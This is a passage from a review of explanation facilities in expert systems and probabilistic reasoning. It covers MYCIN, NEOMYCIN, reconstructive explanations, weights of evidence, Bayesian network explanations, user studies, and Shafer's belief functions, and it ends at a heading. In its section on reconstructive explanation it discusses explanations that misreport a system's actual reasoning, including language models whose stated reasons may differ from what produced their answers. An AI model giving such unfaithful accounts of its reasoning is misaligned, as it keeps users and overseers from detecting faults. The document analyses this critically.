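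In other places the order does have a purpose. The rule about alcoholism requires that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial, that the patient is over 17 and that the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN checks these in order, so it doesn't ask whether a small child drinks. But the age requirement looks just like a piece of medical evidence, and MYCIN cannot explain that it is there to prevent a silly question. When Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order in which it completes them, he found a sensible plan that nobody had written down in the system. It works from the general to the specific. MYCIN establishes that there is an infection, then that it is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, and only then considers particular bacteria.

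Clancey's next program, NEOMYCIN, states the plan in separate rules that mention no diseases. One rule, which comes after the rule for common causes, is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". In a case of bacterial meningitis, the program looks up which organisms are labelled "unusual causes" and adds them to its list of possibilities. It can apply the same rule to any other disease with labelled causes and explain the rule to a student. In an example from Southwick, a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and NEOMYCIN replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history.

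An article by Chandrasekaran, Michael Tanner and John Josephson, reprinted in Chandrasekaran's report, extends this approach beyond medicine. They argue that expert systems solve a small number of general types of problem, each with its own strategies. One type is hierarchical classification, in which the program works down a tree of categories. If it establishes a category, it examines the subcategories, and if it rejects a category, it also rejects everything below it. Builders who use a programming language designed for this type of problem get a trace that already contains terms such as "establish" and "reject".

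In one invented dialogue, a user asks why the program is asking about exposure to anaesthetics. It replies that it was trying to establish whether the patient has hepatitis. When the user asks why again, it explains that it has already established liver disease, that hepatitis is a subcategory, and that rejecting hepatitis would let it reject every type at once. Another user asks why the program didn't consider portal hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the vein that leads to the liver. The program answers that it had ruled out circulatory diseases and that its strategy is to skip special cases of anything it has ruled out. This answer needs both the trace, which supplies the first half, and the strategy, which supplies the second.

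Explaining the strategy can also lead a user to a doubtful number that a list of successful rules would omit. Suppose a program rules out circulatory diseases because their score is too low, and so never checks for portal hypertension. The rules behind its final diagnosis don't include the certainty factor that ruled out those diseases, but a user who knows the strategy can ask about it.

Chandrasekaran and his colleagues tested their ideas on the Mission Planning Assistant, a prototype that plans air attacks. Each of its roughly 200 components is responsible for explaining its own decisions. In one example, the component that rates the A-10 aircraft reports that it ruled the plane out because the target had surface-to-air missiles, even though the weather was good. Its output also shows that the program was choosing an aircraft at the time, and the user can then ask the component in charge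 of that choice for its strategy. The prototype was incomplete as a planner, and the researchers describe its ability to generate complete explanations as limited.

### Explanations built separately from the reasoning

All of these methods examine the program's own knowledge and its record of what it did. Chandrasekaran calls this "introspecting" and contrasts it with "concocting", or justifying the conclusion with an argument that does not depend on how the program reached it. He compares concocting to a mathematical proof, which can convince readers without retracing how the mathematician discovered the theorem.

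Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, take the second approach. They object that existing explanations are little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than its users. In their method, the expert system follows a line of reasoning, and a separate problem-solving process then constructs a line of explanation. As Wick describes it, this process looks for plausible connections between some elements of the original reasoning, and it may add information the expert system never used.

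Wick's main argument is that human experts do the same. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from other sources, such as textbooks. He suggests this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. The approach also lets engineers choose the best method for solving a problem, even if users couldn't follow it, and explain the answer by a simpler route. Wick adds that explaining can reveal mistakes, as people often discover when they describe a problem to a colleague. Trying to justify a rule that a system has learned from experience, for example, might reveal exceptions to it.

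A reconstructed explanation can misreport what the system did and so hide a fault. According to Fennel and Johannes, Wick and Thompson argue that such an explanation may not reflect the reasoning process at all. In Davis's demonstration with TEIRESIAS, the program listed the rules that had failed, and from that list the expert worked out that a rule was missing. A reconstructive program might have found a plausible textbook argument for *Pseudomonas*, and the expert would have had no reason to keep looking.

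Certainty factors also mislead users when an explanation presents a different argument from the one the system used. If the original reasoning gave a conclusion a factor of .7, a user who sees this number beside the new argument will take it as the strength of that argument, although it came from other rules. If one of those rules has a factor with no recorded evidence, the user will not see that either.

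These difficulties remain despite the comparisons with experts and mathematicians. Experts may fill gaps in their memory with things that didn't happen. A reader can judge a proof without knowing how it was discovered because they can check every step, but a medical argument contains uncertain steps and may leave out evidence against its conclusion. A good separate argument can still help someone decide whether to accept a conclusion. But the user needs the trace to find out whether the program is working properly or which of its numbers affected the result.

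Wick also suggests that a system could assign more confidence to a hypothesis when several problem-solving methods support it. This makes sense if the methods use different evidence, but if they all rely on the same expert's estimates, the system would count one opinion several times.

Fennel and Johannes accept that an explanation need not reflect the whole reasoning process, but they want it to give at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and the search strategy. This is sensible but too vague to check. It would be safer to tell users when an explanation is a reconstruction and to keep the trace available beside it. The same precaution makes sense for language models, because their stated reasons may not be what produced their answers.

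### Acceptance and better decisions

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested how the three kinds of explanation change users' beliefs about a system's conclusions. In a laboratory experiment, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system that provided trace explanations, justifications and strategic explanations. Ye and Johnson found that explanations can make the advice more acceptable, and that justifications were the most effective at changing attitudes toward the system.

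This fits Clancey's experience that a rule without its reason is of little use to a student. But the experiment involved only 20 auditors and was about acceptance. A justification that makes people more willing to accept good advice may do the same for bad advice. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions rest on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields, people may take a long time to notice that a persuasive explanation has led them to the wrong decision.

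More recent research also suggests that explanations strongly influence what people believe. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports three user studies of how people react to information that conflicts with their beliefs. Participants consistently preferred to revise their beliefs in line with an explanation, even where classical theories of belief change would not necessarily predict this. If users of expert systems do the same, a wrong explanation could change their minds about more than the system's conclusion. The studies did not test whether people who revised their beliefs this way made better decisions.

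Southwick would judge explanations by whether users can act on a conclusion or refute it, a stricter standard than whether they accept it. He warns that an explanation can leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it. An experiment could test this by including some wrong conclusions and counting how many the auditors reject with each kind of explanation.

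## Explaining a probability at several levels

An auditor can read a rule and disagree with it, but a program that applies Bayes' theorem gives its users only arithmetic to read, and Davis doubted that this could mean much to a physician. *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (Elsaesser, 2013) quotes a similar view from Barr and Feigenbaum (1982). They accepted that a Bayesian program may diagnose effectively, but said that physicians do not reason this way, "no matter what level of detail is chosen", and that outsiders would find the program's actions hard to interpret.

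Most of the early replies to this doubt appeared between about 1985 and 1990, although their online editions carry later dates. Elsaesser's reply starts with a common mistake. If a drug test detects 90 percent of users, many people conclude that someone who tests positive is 90 percent likely to be a user. But that probability also depends on how common drug use is and how often non-users test positive. Elsaesser observes that MYCIN's printed rules have the same form as this inference and may encourage the mistake.

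Elsaesser's program instead puts the whole calculation into words. In an example about a chemical that might cause cancer, it describes the prior as "not quite an even chance" and calls the positive laboratory result quite likely for a chemical of this class. It concludes that the chemical is somewhat more likely than before to be a carcinogen, and that this is now highly probable.

Elsaesser tested such explanations on staff of the MITRE Corporation. Two groups of about 50 people received the same seven problems of this type, but one group also had an explanation printed before each question. Everyone answered by choosing one of five probability ranges. Most people without the explanations ignored the prior, and the answers of those with explanations were noticeably closer to the correct range. But the program's explanations end by giving the answer in words, so participants could have chosen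 the right range by matching it to that phrase, without following the reasoning.

### Weights of evidence

A better reply would let users check the calculation for themselves, and a change of scale makes this fairly easy. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. A finding E multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis H by its likelihood ratio, as sneezing did for the cold. Another finding, F, multiplies the odds again:

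posterior odds = prior odds × P(E|H)/P(E|not H) × P(F|H,E)/P(F|not H,E)

The last ratio is awkward because it depends on E. It simplifies to P(F|H)/P(F|not H) if the findings are conditionally independent, which means that E gives no further information about F once we know whether H is true. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w(E) + w(F) + …

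where w(E) = log [P(E|H)/P(E|not H)]

Each w is the weight of evidence of a finding. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed the measure in 1878 and chose the name because the terms add up like weights on a scale. Alan Turing and several others later rediscovered it.

Under conditional independence, a finding keeps the same weight whatever other findings the program has. Horvitz and Heckerman show that a certainty factor, even as originally defined, changes with the other findings. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises a prior of .01 to .5, so its certainty factor is about .5. If other findings have already raised the probability to .5, the same finding raises it to .99, so its certainty factor is .98. A stable weight is much easier to explain, since the user has to learn only once how much a finding counts.

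### The balance sheet

Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones used weights of evidence for explanation in 1984. According to Šutovský's *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks* (2013), they proposed a balance sheet with supporting findings on one side and opposing findings on the other. Their example was about peptic ulcers.

The sheet below has a similar layout but uses invented numbers. The example is again the person who may have a cold, with prior odds of 1 to 9. A sore throat has a likelihood ratio of 6 and a cough has one of 3. Itchy eyes have a ratio of 0.5, since they point to an allergy instead. The weights are in centibans, or 100 times the base-10 logarithm of each ratio.

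| Item | Odds or likelihood ratio | For a cold | Against a cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | | 95.4 |
| Sore throat | 6 | 77.8 | |
| Cough | 3 | 47.7 | |
| Itchy eyes | 0.5 | | 30.1 |
| Total | 1 to 1 | 125.5 | 125.5 |

The two sides are equal, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the probability of a cold is 0.5. Multiplication gives the same odds: 1/9 × 6 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.

A program can show this calculation at several levels of detail. The shortest answer is the probability. A longer one gives the two totals, so the user can see that the .5 comes from large weights on both sides and not from a lack of information. The next level shows the separate lines, and the level below that shows two conditional probabilities for each line. For the sore throat, these might be .6 for people with a cold and .1 for everyone else.

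The program could also hide the smaller lines, but together they can matter. If it showed only weights above 50, the user would see the prior and the sore throat, which alone give a probability of .4. Adding a line for "other findings", with their net weight of 17.6, would make the displayed weights add up to the correct total.

The prior affects the result more than any other line on the sheet, but no finding supports it. A physician can look at the throat again, but examining this patient can't confirm or refute prior odds of 1 to 9, which come from a count of other people or from somebody's estimate. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the same three findings would give odds of 2.25 to 1, a probability of .69. The sheet does show the prior, which MYCIN never stored. Somebody also had to supply the likelihood ratios, and a physician who confirms the sore throat still doesn't know why its ratio is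 6 to 1.

The sum is wrong when findings overlap. Suppose everyone with a sore throat coughs. Once the physician knows about the sore throat, the cough adds no information, so its likelihood ratio should be 1, not 3. The correct odds of a cold are then 1 to 3, a probability of .25, half what the sheet shows.

The program can avoid this error by computing each weight given the findings already on the sheet, but then the weights depend on the order of the findings. If the sore throat comes first, it has a weight of 77.8 and the cough has none. If the cough comes first, it has a weight of 47.7 and the sore throat has 30.1. Both sheets have the right total, but the cough looks irrelevant on the first and more important than the sore throat on the second.

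### Following evidence through a network

In a Bayesian network, a finding often affects the hypothesis through other variables, and an explanation has to include some of them. Šutovský describes a method by Madigan and colleagues (1997) that draws weights of evidence as coloured bands between the nodes. The outer width of a band shows how much a variable could contribute if its value were certain, and the inner width shows how much the evidence actually contributes. Users can see where the evidence weakens on its way to the hypothesis. The method requires a single path from each finding to the hypothesis, so other networks have to be converted first.

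Norton (2013), in *An Explanation Mechanism for Bayesian Inferencing Systems*, explains a change in one variable by a change in a neighbouring one. When the probability of a hypothesis H changes, the program searches the variables grouped with it for the event E that has the largest effect:

effect = [P(H and E) − P(H)P(E)] × [change in P(H)] × [change in P(E)]

The part before the two changes measures how strongly the events go together. In Norton's example, evidence that a driver in an accident had drunk nothing lowers the probability that the driver was impaired from .05 to .01, and the probability of a ticket from .09 to .06. The probability of a ticket is .70 higher for an impaired driver than in general, so the measure of association is .05 × .70 = .035. Multiplying this by the two changes, −.03 and −.04, gives an effect of about .00004. This figure has no meaning by itself and is used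 only to rank possible explanations. An event whose probability changed in the wrong direction to explain the lower probability of a ticket would have a negative effect.

Norton's program explains the result at two levels of detail. A typical user is told that a ticket became less likely because impairment became less likely. A knowledge engineer, who builds and maintains the system, also sees the correlation and the four probabilities. Another setting traces the causes further back, from the ticket to impairment, drunkenness and the number of drinks. The engineer has to enter these causal links because the correlation is the same in both directions. Without them, the program may explain that a faulty car became more likely because a ticket did.

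In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) first studied how people handle such problems without a computer. They asked participants to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing at the house of a new acquaintance. He may have a cold, or a cat may have set off an allergy. Harry then notices small paw prints and later hears a small dog barking. Most participants easily judged that the paw prints make a cold less likely and that the barking makes it more likely again. Some traced the evidence from one event to the next, but comparing short stories that fitted the facts was more common. Henrion and Druzdzel turned both strategies into methods of explanation.

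Qualitative propagation follows the direction of each change and ignores its size. The barking makes a dog more likely. The dog accounts for the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely, and so does an allergy. An allergy is now a less likely explanation for the sneezing, so a cold becomes more likely. The program multiplies the signs of the four steps (+, −, +, −), and the result is a plus.

The minus signs need some justification, because two causes of the same effect do not always compete. Suppose that A and B are independent causes of an effect C, and that we have observed C. Henrion and Druzdzel prove that learning of A then lowers the probability of B, or leaves it unchanged, exactly when

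P(C | both) × P(C | neither) ≤ P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

The earlier numbers for a cold and an allergy satisfy this condition, since .96 × 0 is less than .8 × .8. A fire that needs both fuel and a spark shows the opposite pattern, because someone who sees smoke and then finds fuel has more reason to suspect a spark.

Harry can't tell from the signs alone how much the barking matters. The probabilities in Henrion and Druzdzel's network imply that the barking raises the probability of a cold from about .27 to .44, but a rise of .01 would produce the same explanation.

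Their scenario method does give numerical probabilities. If Harry knows only that he is sneezing, the two main stories are that he has a cold and there is no cat (.47), or that he has no cold and a cat has set off his allergy (.48). Less likely stories that include a cold add about .06, so the probability of a cold is .52. The program explains that the two main stories are about equally likely because a cold (.08) and a cat (.1) were about equally unlikely to begin with.

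The program groups the least likely stories together, as long as they make up less than 15 percent of the probability on their side. Users can change this limit to get a longer or shorter explanation. The program also prints the total probability of the stories it leaves out, which is an advantage over the short explanations of kidney stones, which gave users no sign of what was missing. But a limit based on probability can hide the most important story. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that in medicine, an unlikely scenario that ends in death may deserve a place in the list.

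Their program can print words and numbers together, as in "very unlikely (p=0.08)". This is sensible because people use words for probability loosely. In *How much more probable is "much more probable"?* (Elsaesser and Henrion, 2013), 19 people chose phrases for 747 changes in probability. Their choices depended mainly on the difference between the two probabilities, and less on their ratio or the ratio of the odds. A scale based on the responses matched 72 percent of the choices.

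By this scale, Elsaesser's program used the wrong phrase for the suspected carcinogen. It described a rise of at least 37 percentage points as "somewhat more likely", while the participants would generally have said "a great deal more likely". The scale also does not reflect the weight of the evidence. A rise from .50 to .54 and a rise from .01 to .05 both count as "a little more likely", but the first requires evidence with a weight of 7 centibans and the second requires 72.

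### From an outbreak to groups of patients

Listing findings one by one is hopeless in a very large network. Šutovský worked with PANDA-CDCA, a network that looks for outbreaks of disease in the complaints of emergency patients. It contains a small subnetwork for every person in the monitored area, and its developers tested it with a population of 423,000. Šutovský's hierarchical method starts at the conclusion and works down:

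1. The program gives the probability of an outbreak, which is .9999 in the example.
2. Assuming that there is an outbreak, it names the most probable disease, here botulism with a probability of .998.
3. It groups patients who have the same complaint and ranks the groups by how strongly they favour botulism. A group of 36 patients with difficulty swallowing comes first, with a likelihood ratio of 22. Next are 29 patients with slurred speech, with a ratio of 18.

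The method assumes that the patients are independent of each other once we know the disease and how far it has spread. The program can then assess each group separately. The assumption is reasonable for botulism, but not strictly true of a contagious disease.

The generated text could mislead a public health official because it presents the 36 patients as making botulism 22 times more probable relative to other outbreak diseases, when the factor of 22 applies to the odds. If botulism already had a probability of .5, a likelihood ratio of 22 would raise it to .96. The text comes with a bar chart of how each group changes the odds. Šutovský warns that a bar's size can depend on its place in the sequence, as with the sore throat and the cough.

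### Three levels for one patient

For a single patient, a program can measure how much a finding matters by deleting it and recalculating. Suermondt's program INSITE (1992) worked in this way, but users had to set the threshold for what counted as important. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, adapted the approach for emergency medicine, where physicians have no time to adjust settings. Their method works as follows:

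1. The program deletes one finding, recalculates the probability of the condition and measures the distance between the old and new results. It then restores the finding and moves on to the next.
2. It sets a threshold for importance. It begins with the distance from the final probability to a point halfway back to the prior, and lowers the threshold until at least half of the findings pass.
3. It lists the findings that pass, in order of impact, and separates those that support the overall change from those that oppose it. This is the top level of the explanation.
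4. It looks for unobserved variables close to the condition in the network: its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. It keeps those that lie between an important finding and the condition, and reports how their probabilities have changed. This is the middle level.
5. For each of these intermediate variables, it lists the findings that support or oppose the change. This is the most detailed level.

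The measure of distance is

D = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of each possible state with and without the finding. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra importance to changes near certainty. Kyrimi and Marsh, in *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in 'Hybrid' Bayesian Networks for Supporting Clinical Decision Making*, had used the same three levels with another measure, which is not always defined when a probability is zero.

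A small example in the article shows the threshold's effect. Six findings together raise a probability from .097 to .2. Deleting them one at a time gives .19, .15, .27, .11, .21 and .26. The halfway point is .1485, at a distance of .048 from .2, and only the deletions that give .27, .11 and .26 move the probability further than this. Of these three findings, only the one whose deletion gives .11 supports the increase, because the probability would be lower without it. The user therefore sees one finding for the increase and two against it, although the probability has doubled. The finding whose deletion gives .15 also supports the increase, but the user doesn't see it because its distance of .047 is just below the threshold.

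The article's main case is an injured patient who may develop coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood doesn't clot properly. The program estimates the probability at 11 percent and reports this as a 14 percent increase in risk over the average trauma patient. The increase is relative, so the average patient's risk must be slightly below 10 percent.

At the top level, four findings support the increase. The patient received at least 500 ml of fluids before reaching hospital, scored 5 on the Glasgow Coma Scale (deep unconsciousness), has blood in the chest and suffered a high-energy injury. The program marks the first three as very important. A systolic blood pressure of 168, the absence of a long-bone fracture and a lactate level of 0.9 count against the increase.

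The middle level introduces two variables that nobody has observed directly. There is a 95 percent probability that the oxygen supply to the patient's tissues is normal, and a 49 percent probability that the tissue injury is severe, more than three times the average. The most detailed level connects these variables to the findings. For example, the blood pressure and lactate level support a normal oxygen supply, while the blood in the chest counts against it.

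The middle level seems the most informative in this case. A physician can see that the patient is probably badly hurt but still has good circulation, and that these two facts largely cancel out. The label "very important" is less helpful because it means that deleting this one finding would change the probability more than deleting all the evidence would. The evidence as a whole moves the probability by little more than one percentage point, so even a moderate finding can receive the label.

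Deleting findings one at a time can also miss important ones. If either of two findings is enough to establish a diagnosis, deleting one changes nothing because the other remains, so both look unimportant. Kyrimi and colleagues accept this risk because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of findings. INSITE tried combinations when there was time. Otherwise, it checked whether the findings it had selected could produce roughly the same result alone. That check would be a useful addition here.

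Even the most detailed level omits the conditional probabilities in the network's tables. Lacave and Díez treat displaying a network's contents as a separate task, which they call explaining the model. A physician who doubts how much a low coma score should count would also need that kind of explanation and a record of where the table came from.

### Explanations for belief functions

Some expert systems use belief functions, which measure how far the evidence supports a proposition. The support for a proposition and for its negation need not add up to one. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining evidential analyses*, report that such systems had only the most rudimentary explanations. They base their method on sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a conclusion changes when an input changes, so that an explanation can concentrate on the inputs that make the most difference.

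In an invented example, two independent witnesses report that a bridge is closed. One report alone would support this to degree .6 and the other to degree .5, and together they support it to degree .8. Removing the stronger report would lower the support more, so that report should come first in the explanation. An analyst can also vary the .6 to see whether the conclusion depends on it. This would show whether the .6 is worth questioning, but not what evidence it rests on.

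### Effects on users

Suermondt and Cooper (1993) tested INSITE's explanations with ALARM, a 37-node network that helps anaesthetists interpret monitoring data. According to Šutovský, clinicians judged patient cases without help and then again with ALARM's advice, either alone or with an explanation. After seeing the advice alone, they made more incorrect diagnoses than before. They made fewer new mistakes when they also had an explanation, and the difference was statistically significant. They were also more confident with explanations.

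This result is encouraging because it concerns mistakes and not just acceptance. But Šutovský's summary doesn't give the number of clinicians or the size of the effect, so it is hard to know how many mistakes the explanations prevented. The clinicians rated the effects of evidence on intermediate variables among the least helpful features, although Kyrimi and colleagues later built two of their three levels around these effects.

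Kyrimi and colleagues gave ten cases to 16 clinicians, who first assessed each case without the program. They then saw the program's prediction for every case, with an explanation for half of them. In 71 percent of the initial responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician considered important. This measure is generous, since an explanation that listed every finding would have scored perfectly.

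The explanations did not increase trust in the predictions (p = .82) or change what the clinicians would do next. Clinicians rated the risk higher with an explanation than without one for patients who did have coagulopathy (p = .048), but the explanation did not lower the ratings for other patients (p = .98). The researchers ran several such tests, so a result this close to the usual limit of .05 could easily be due to chance. About 65 percent of responses rated the explanation as clear. The clinicians liked the top level and found the most detailed level too complicated.

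The researchers also chose only cases in which the program was right, so the study can't show whether an explanation would help a clinician notice a wrong prediction.

Šutovský did include wrong advice in two of 16 simulated scenarios. The 22 participants, mostly graduate students, first judged each scenario from patient counts alone. They then judged half of the scenarios again with the program's probabilities, and the other half with both the probabilities and an explanation. The share of correctly identified diseases rose from 62.5 to 72.7 percent with the probabilities alone, and from 69.3 to 73.9 percent with the explanation. The explanation had no statistically significant effect on disease identification, the estimated probability of an outbreak, the estimated number of patients or confidence. Šutovský calculates that it would take about 466 participants to confirm an effect on the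 outbreak estimates as small as the one in the study.

Those estimates were poor in every condition. The average error was about .64 at first, .56 with the program's probabilities and .54 with the explanation, while answering .5 every time would have given an error of .5. Šutovský suspects that participants stayed too close to the prior probability of an outbreak, which the instructions gave as .05. In fact, 14 of the 16 scenarios contained an outbreak, and participants had learned that the scenarios might not follow the prior. If Šutovský is right, the prior influenced their answers more than the explanations did.

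## When a probability is constructed from specified evidence

Anyone who doubts a prior, such as the .05 in Šutovský's instructions, needs to know what evidence it came from and how somebody turned that evidence into a number. In *Constructive Probability*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (1981) argues that people start with vague beliefs and construct a probability by examining their evidence. He rejects the idea that they carry precise probabilities in their heads for an interviewer to collect.

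A constructed judgment is a probability that someone reaches by listing evidence, assessing its strength and combining the assessments by a stated method. An undocumented judgment is a probability with no recorded evidence.

Shafer assesses the strength of evidence by comparing it with canonical examples, simple cases of chance where everyone agrees on the probability. One example is drawing a ball at random from an urn with eight red balls and two white ones. Someone who gives a claim a probability of .8 judges that their evidence supports it about as strongly as the urn's contents support the prediction that the ball will be red. The comparison doesn't imply that chance decides whether the claim is true.

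### The age of two rooms

One of Shafer's examples is his own house in Kansas. He wanted to know which of two adjoining rooms was the original building. One had a concrete floor and the other an oak floor. Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, lists five pieces of evidence and scores how strongly each supports whatever it most directly suggests:

| Evidence | Degree of support |
|---|---|
| The partition between the rooms was probably once an outside wall | .80 |
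| The concrete under the partition seems to be part of the concrete floor | .98 |
| The footing under the oak floor seems too weak for an outside wall | .50 |
| Stubs in the attic may be old rafters for the concrete room | .80 |
| A neighbour thinks the original building was a quarry office | .08 |

Shafer reasons that if the partition was once an outside wall and stands on the concrete floor, the concrete room must be older. He treats the items of evidence as independent, so the first two together support this conclusion to degree .80 × .98 = .784. The other combinations of items bring the total support to .98.

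A reader who disputes any line of the table can work out how changing it would affect the total. Lowering the first score from .80 to .50 reduces the total only to .95. Without the neighbour's report, the total still rounds to .98.

Shafer analysed the same evidence with Bayes' theorem and again reports .98. But his table for this analysis gives a probability for each possible history of the house, and the probabilities of the histories in which the concrete room came first add up to more than .999. The .98 looks like a slip. It doesn't affect the conclusion, but a reader can find it only because Shafer wrote down the intermediate numbers.

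### Total-evidence and conditioning designs

Someone who constructs a probability has to decide which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Shafer and Tversky (1983), in *Weighing Evidence*, call this plan a design. Suppose you want to estimate how many eggs the United States produces each day. You could guess the number of chickens and how many eggs each one lays, or the number of people and how many eggs each one eats, with an allowance for waste and exports. Most people know more about the second pair of questions, so the second design is better for them.

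In a total-evidence design, the analyst bases every probability on everything she knows. Shafer and Tversky's example is a 1,650-yard swimming race. After 1,000 yards, Curt is swimming much faster than ever before, and his nearest rival, Cowan, is about seven seconds behind. The analyst has followed Curt's team for several seasons but knows Cowan only by name. The table shows her probabilities for what each swimmer will or can do, and its cells give the probability that Curt wins in each case.

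| | Cowan can speed up (.10) | Cowan can only keep his pace (.70) | Cowan must slow down (.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt keeps his pace (.85) | .5 | 1 | 1 |
| Curt slows by less than 3% (.03) | .2 | 1 | 1 |
| Curt slows by 3% or more (.07) | 0 | 0 | .5 |
| Curt collapses (.05) | .2 | .7 | .8 |

Weighting each cell by the probabilities of its row and column gives Curt a .88 chance of winning. Some evidence supports the row and column probabilities. Curt is known as a steady swimmer, and the figures for Cowan reflect how often swimmers in the league slow down or have energy left in the second half of a race. Shafer and Tversky are less comfortable with the values in the cells and admit that some of them seem to be "pure speculation".

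These guesses have a limited effect on Curt's chance of winning. The zeros and ones follow from the distance between the swimmers, because Cowan, at his present pace, would catch Curt only if Curt slowed by 3 percent. The other six cells cover cases with a total probability of .152. Whatever numbers go into them, Curt's chance of winning stays between .792 and .944, as long as the margins are right.

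In a conditioning design, the analyst sets aside part of the evidence, bases prior probabilities on the rest, and then uses Bayes' theorem to update them with the part set aside. Shafer and Tversky apply this design to the question of whether three forms of early human fossil from Kenya belong to one, two or three species. The palaeontologists Alan Walker and Richard Leakey had discussed the evidence in words, and Shafer and Tversky supplied numbers to match.

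They began with a theoretical argument that two such species could not live side by side once one of them had culture, and on this basis gave the one-species hypothesis a prior of .75. The argument gave no basis for dividing the remaining .25 among the four other hypotheses. They gave .10 to three species and .05 to each of three ways of grouping the fossils into two species. They then added the physical differences between the forms and the absence of two of them from the Far East. Each of these findings counted 100 to 1 against a single species compared with three. The final probability of three species was .80.

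Shafer and Tversky call their division of the .25 a compromise between two artificial symmetries. Dividing it equally among the four hypotheses would lower the final .80 to .67. Giving half to three species and half to the two-species hypotheses would raise it to .86. The evidence therefore rules out the one-species hypothesis under any of these priors, but the exact support for three species depends partly on a prior chosen without evidence.

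*Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (Shafer, 2013), a 1985 paper with a later online date, explains why this happens so often. An analyst who conditions on a fact has to pretend not to know it and then judge how probable it would be under each hypothesis. This requires more numbers than a direct judgment would, and the analyst can't base them on the fact itself. An analyst who conditions on all the strongest facts has, in Shafer's words, "used our best evidence up", and has little left to support the new numbers. Some Bayesians would reply that a rational person should have these probabilities anyway. Shafer would instead condition on only some of the facts and use the others to support the priors and likelihoods.

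The problem is smaller for a system that handles many similar cases. A hospital can look up how often past patients with a disease had a fever, so it still has evidence for its probabilities after conditioning on one patient's fever. Shafer expected most systems of this kind to use Bayesian designs.

Conditioning can also correct a bias. Shafer and Tversky repeat the story of a company that expected high demand for a new product but changed its forecast to low demand after a slightly unfavourable market test, even though similar tests had been unreliable. If the company had first written down a forecast without the test and then assessed how much the test should count, it might have given the result less weight.

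### Fred and the slippery streets

Belief functions let us construct a judgment when some of the numbers for a Bayesian design are missing. In Shafer's example, about 80 percent of the time Fred truthfully reports what he knows. The rest of the time, he says whatever comes into his head. Fred says that the streets outside are slippery.

If Fred is being truthful, the streets are slippery. If he is being careless, they may or may not be. His remark therefore supports "slippery" to degree .8 and "not slippery" to degree 0, leaving .2 uncommitted. The zero means only that Fred has given no reason to think the streets are safe.

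The general formula is

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that implies A

where m(B) is the share of belief committed to B and to nothing more specific. The shares add up to 1. For Fred, m(slippery) = .8 and m(slippery or not slippery) = .2. The canonical example is a machine that broadcasts truths when it is working, which happens with a known chance, and is completely unpredictable when it isn't.

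A Bayesian who wants to use Fred's 80 percent needs two more numbers. One is p, the probability that the streets are slippery on other evidence. The other is q, the probability that a careless remark by Fred happens to be accurate. The probability that the streets are slippery and Fred says so is p(.8 + .2q). The probability that they are not slippery and he still says so is .2(1 − p)(1 − q). Bayes' theorem then gives

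P(slippery | Fred's remark) = (.8p + .2pq) / (.8p + .2pq + .2(1 − p)(1 − q))

| | q = .1 | q = .5 | q = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = .1 | .34 | .50 | .84 |
| p = .5 | .82 | .90 | .98 |
| p = .9 | .98 | .99 | 1.00 |

These inputs differ greatly in their evidence. The .8 comes from experience with Fred. There may be some evidence for p, such as the season or last night's weather. Shafer thinks q is the weak point, because he may have no idea how often Fred's careless remarks turn out to be true. When p is .5, the formula reduces to .8 + .2q, so the whole range from .82 to .98 comes from q, the input with no evidence.

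A critic could say that the Bayesian formula gives the correct probability even if nobody knows what it is, so .8 is almost certainly wrong. Shafer answers that q has a correct value only if Fred's careless remarks resemble a game of chance, and he can't fit them to that model. This is a good answer for q, but it doesn't make .8 a safe minimum, because the table gives a probability of .50 when q is .5 and the streets are slippery only one day in ten. Shafer accepts that the Bayesian argument is better when there is good evidence for p and q.

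Belief functions also need evidence about how their inputs are related. Suppose a thermometer shows 31 degrees Fahrenheit, and Shafer knows that traffic prevents ice from forming on the streets at that temperature. He gives the thermometer a 99 percent chance of working and judges this to be independent of Fred's truthfulness. Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines the two reports as follows:

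1. Multiply the chances for each combination. Fred is truthful and the thermometer works with probability .792, Fred is truthful and it is broken with .008, Fred is careless and it works with .198, and Fred is careless and it is broken with .002.
2. Remove the .792, because the two reports contradict each other and can't both be reliable.
3. Divide the others by their sum, .208.

The result is a degree of belief of .04 that the streets are slippery and .95 that they aren't. But Fred may be more likely to be careless when the thermometer is broken. If his chance of being careless is then 90 percent, the belief that the streets are slippery falls from .04 to .005. Somebody also has to judge whether Fred's carelessness is independent of the thermometer's condition, and that judgment may have no more evidence behind it than q.

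The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has a method for deciding whether items of evidence are independent. Shafer replies in his retrospective, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), that somebody must still judge whether to apply the method to a particular case. He is right that neither Bayesian theory nor his own provides this judgment. A good record should therefore include any assumption of independence and the reason for it.

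### The exchange of 1987

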